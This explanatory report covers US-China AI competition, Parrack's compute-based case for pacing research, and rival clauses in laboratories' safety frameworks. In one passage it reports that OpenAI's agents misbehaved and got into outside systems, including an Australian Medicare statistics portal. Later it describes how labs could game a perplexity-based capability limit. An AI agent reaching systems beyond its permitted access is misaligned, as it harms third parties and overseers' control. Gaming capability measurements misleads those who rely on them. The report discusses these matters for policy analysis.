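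Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined Amodei in calling for pacing, according to Parrack. The White House took a different approach. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

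Bessent went further in November and called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A lead helps defenders, who can use the better model to find and fix weaknesses first. But it does not stop criminals from downloading a six-month-old Chinese model, and it does not protect against accidents in an American laboratory.

Supporters of an American lead also say it makes cooperation more likely. In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible futures for 2028 and argued that engagement with China on safety was most likely to succeed if America had defended its advantage in compute. The economics blog Noahpinion agrees, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party seeks power and would be more willing to compromise with a country comfortably ahead of it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of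 holding such views on faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

The race models support part of each position. A wide lead can make a race safer, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it can also prompt the weaker state to race while the stronger one pauses. Chinese leaders may also doubt that a country restricting their access to chips would treat them fairly once its lead was secure.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

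Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether it would endanger American security. He uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while continuing to use AI throughout the economy. He concludes, from what he calls a preliminary analysis, that the United States can pace research without endangering its security because its most important advantage is several years' lead in compute, not a few months' lead in research.

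Part of the argument for a slower pace is that sprinting may not be faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, which got into systems including a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. A steadier pace might lose little or no time if it avoided such setbacks. Slower research would also give laboratories time to protect their models against theft.

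A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but its research speeds up less than proportionally because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling the speed takes about four times the compute. On these figures, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29 per cent of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security.

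The United States could also run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as many as China. If three American companies each used half a unit for research because they did not share their results, the ratio would still be 15. But if one side had a much better model, the other side's number of copies might matter little.

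Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail. The first is CSIS's point that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If China put all its compute into one laboratory, an American company with a fifth of the American total would still have 1.8 times as much and, by the square-root rule, would work about 1.3 times as fast. A company with a ninth would only match it. Pooling would therefore remove much of the margin that makes pacing possible with little sacrifice, but China would have to give up almost all other uses of AI.

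The second danger is that export controls fail while the United States is slowing down. A leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which could catch up only by growing its compute 3.5-fold relative to the American laboratory's. Smuggling on that scale would be hard to miss, but a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking could close the gap over several years. Pacing is therefore safest with a rule for ending it, such as when Chinese chip production reaches a set level, the kind of trigger recommended in robust decision making.

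The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. If progress is steady, an American laboratory that was three months behind but could work 1.9 times as fast as its rival would catch up in a little over three months. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, the leader might pull ahead faster than extra compute would let the other side catch up. Amodei gives this acceleration as a reason to slow down, and it also makes misjudging the rival more dangerous.

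Parrack's argument is strongest against the claim that any slowdown would let China win the race. It is a weaker guide to how far to slow down, because it depends on one estimate of how compute affects research speed. The result also depends on the reserve of compute. Without it, a country with a six-month lead that worked at half its rival's speed would lose the lead in a year, which is the lower end of the extra time Amodei hopes to gain.

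### Rivals in the laboratories' safety rules

Beliefs about competitors also appear in the safety frameworks that the largest laboratories publish. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. The companies revise these frameworks often, and the versions from 2025 and early 2026 show three ways of taking rivals into account.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. A worst-case assumption about a rival would not meet these conditions, because OpenAI needs confirmation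 of the release.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer and sets no standard of evidence comparable to OpenAI's. It says that safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer has similar ones, and that the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others do the same.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. This clause was easier to trigger than OpenAI's because a forecast could be enough. If Anthropic used it, the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3, from February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. It also dropped the promise to stop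 training by itself if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense if its competitors were moving ahead quickly.

That revision is a documented case of beliefs about rivals changing a safety rule, but it does not prove that Anthropic did less safety work as a result. The best evidence of an effect on the work itself is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most powerful models from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient. The rivals in that case were mainly other American companies with public products, so the pressure came from known competition rather than a guess about a hidden program.

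Competition has not always weakened safety practices. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, and has since begun working with them. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release after its agents misbehaved, despite having strong competitors. Amodei argues that good practices can spread because they help a company recruit, and that rivals become interested in these practices after losing candidates over them. His evidence is the experience of his own company, Anthropic, which has an obvious stake in the claim.

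It is harder to tell whether fear of China shapes government policy or only its rhetoric. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration chose a voluntary accord over binding rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the summit in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation because it could hamper innovation. But an administration that generally disliked regulation might have done the same without a Chinese rival. Fear of China has had its clearest effect on chip exports, which the United States restricted further days before the summit. Those controls limit what China can build, but do not require American laboratories to cut safety work.

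### What talks and capability limits would reveal

Recent agreements between the United States and China could reduce some of this uncertainty, though probably not the uncertainty about who is ahead. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Either government could use the channel to tell the other that an attack by an AI system was accidental, not ordered, which would be valuable in a crisis, when the other might otherwise assume the worst. But governments can use the channel without revealing how capable their models are.

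After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise is some evidence of intent, but a foreign observer cannot tell from looking at a weapon whether a person approved its use. Bessent also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, so it gives neither country a reason to expect the other to slow down.

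Chip controls may make China harder to observe. Chinese companies that rent computers abroad leave records with the foreign owners, whom the US government can question or pressure. If the new restrictions push this work into data centres inside China, China will have less compute, but the United States may know less about how China uses it.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more direct measure on 30 November, Constantin reported. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If every laboratory published this figure for its internal models, each would know more about the others' unreleased models.

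Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to score well on tasks. A laboratory could then build a much more capable system while staying under the limit, and rivals who trusted the measurement would misjudge its strength.

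Embedded evaluators would be harder to fool because they can see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. They could tell competitors whether a laboratory was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing its methods. So far, Anthropic's arrangement and the White House accord cover only American companies. Until the Chinese government accepted embedded evaluators in its country's laboratories, the US government would still have to rely on released models, chip counts and espionage to assess them. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept evaluators unless American laboratories admitted someone it trusted.
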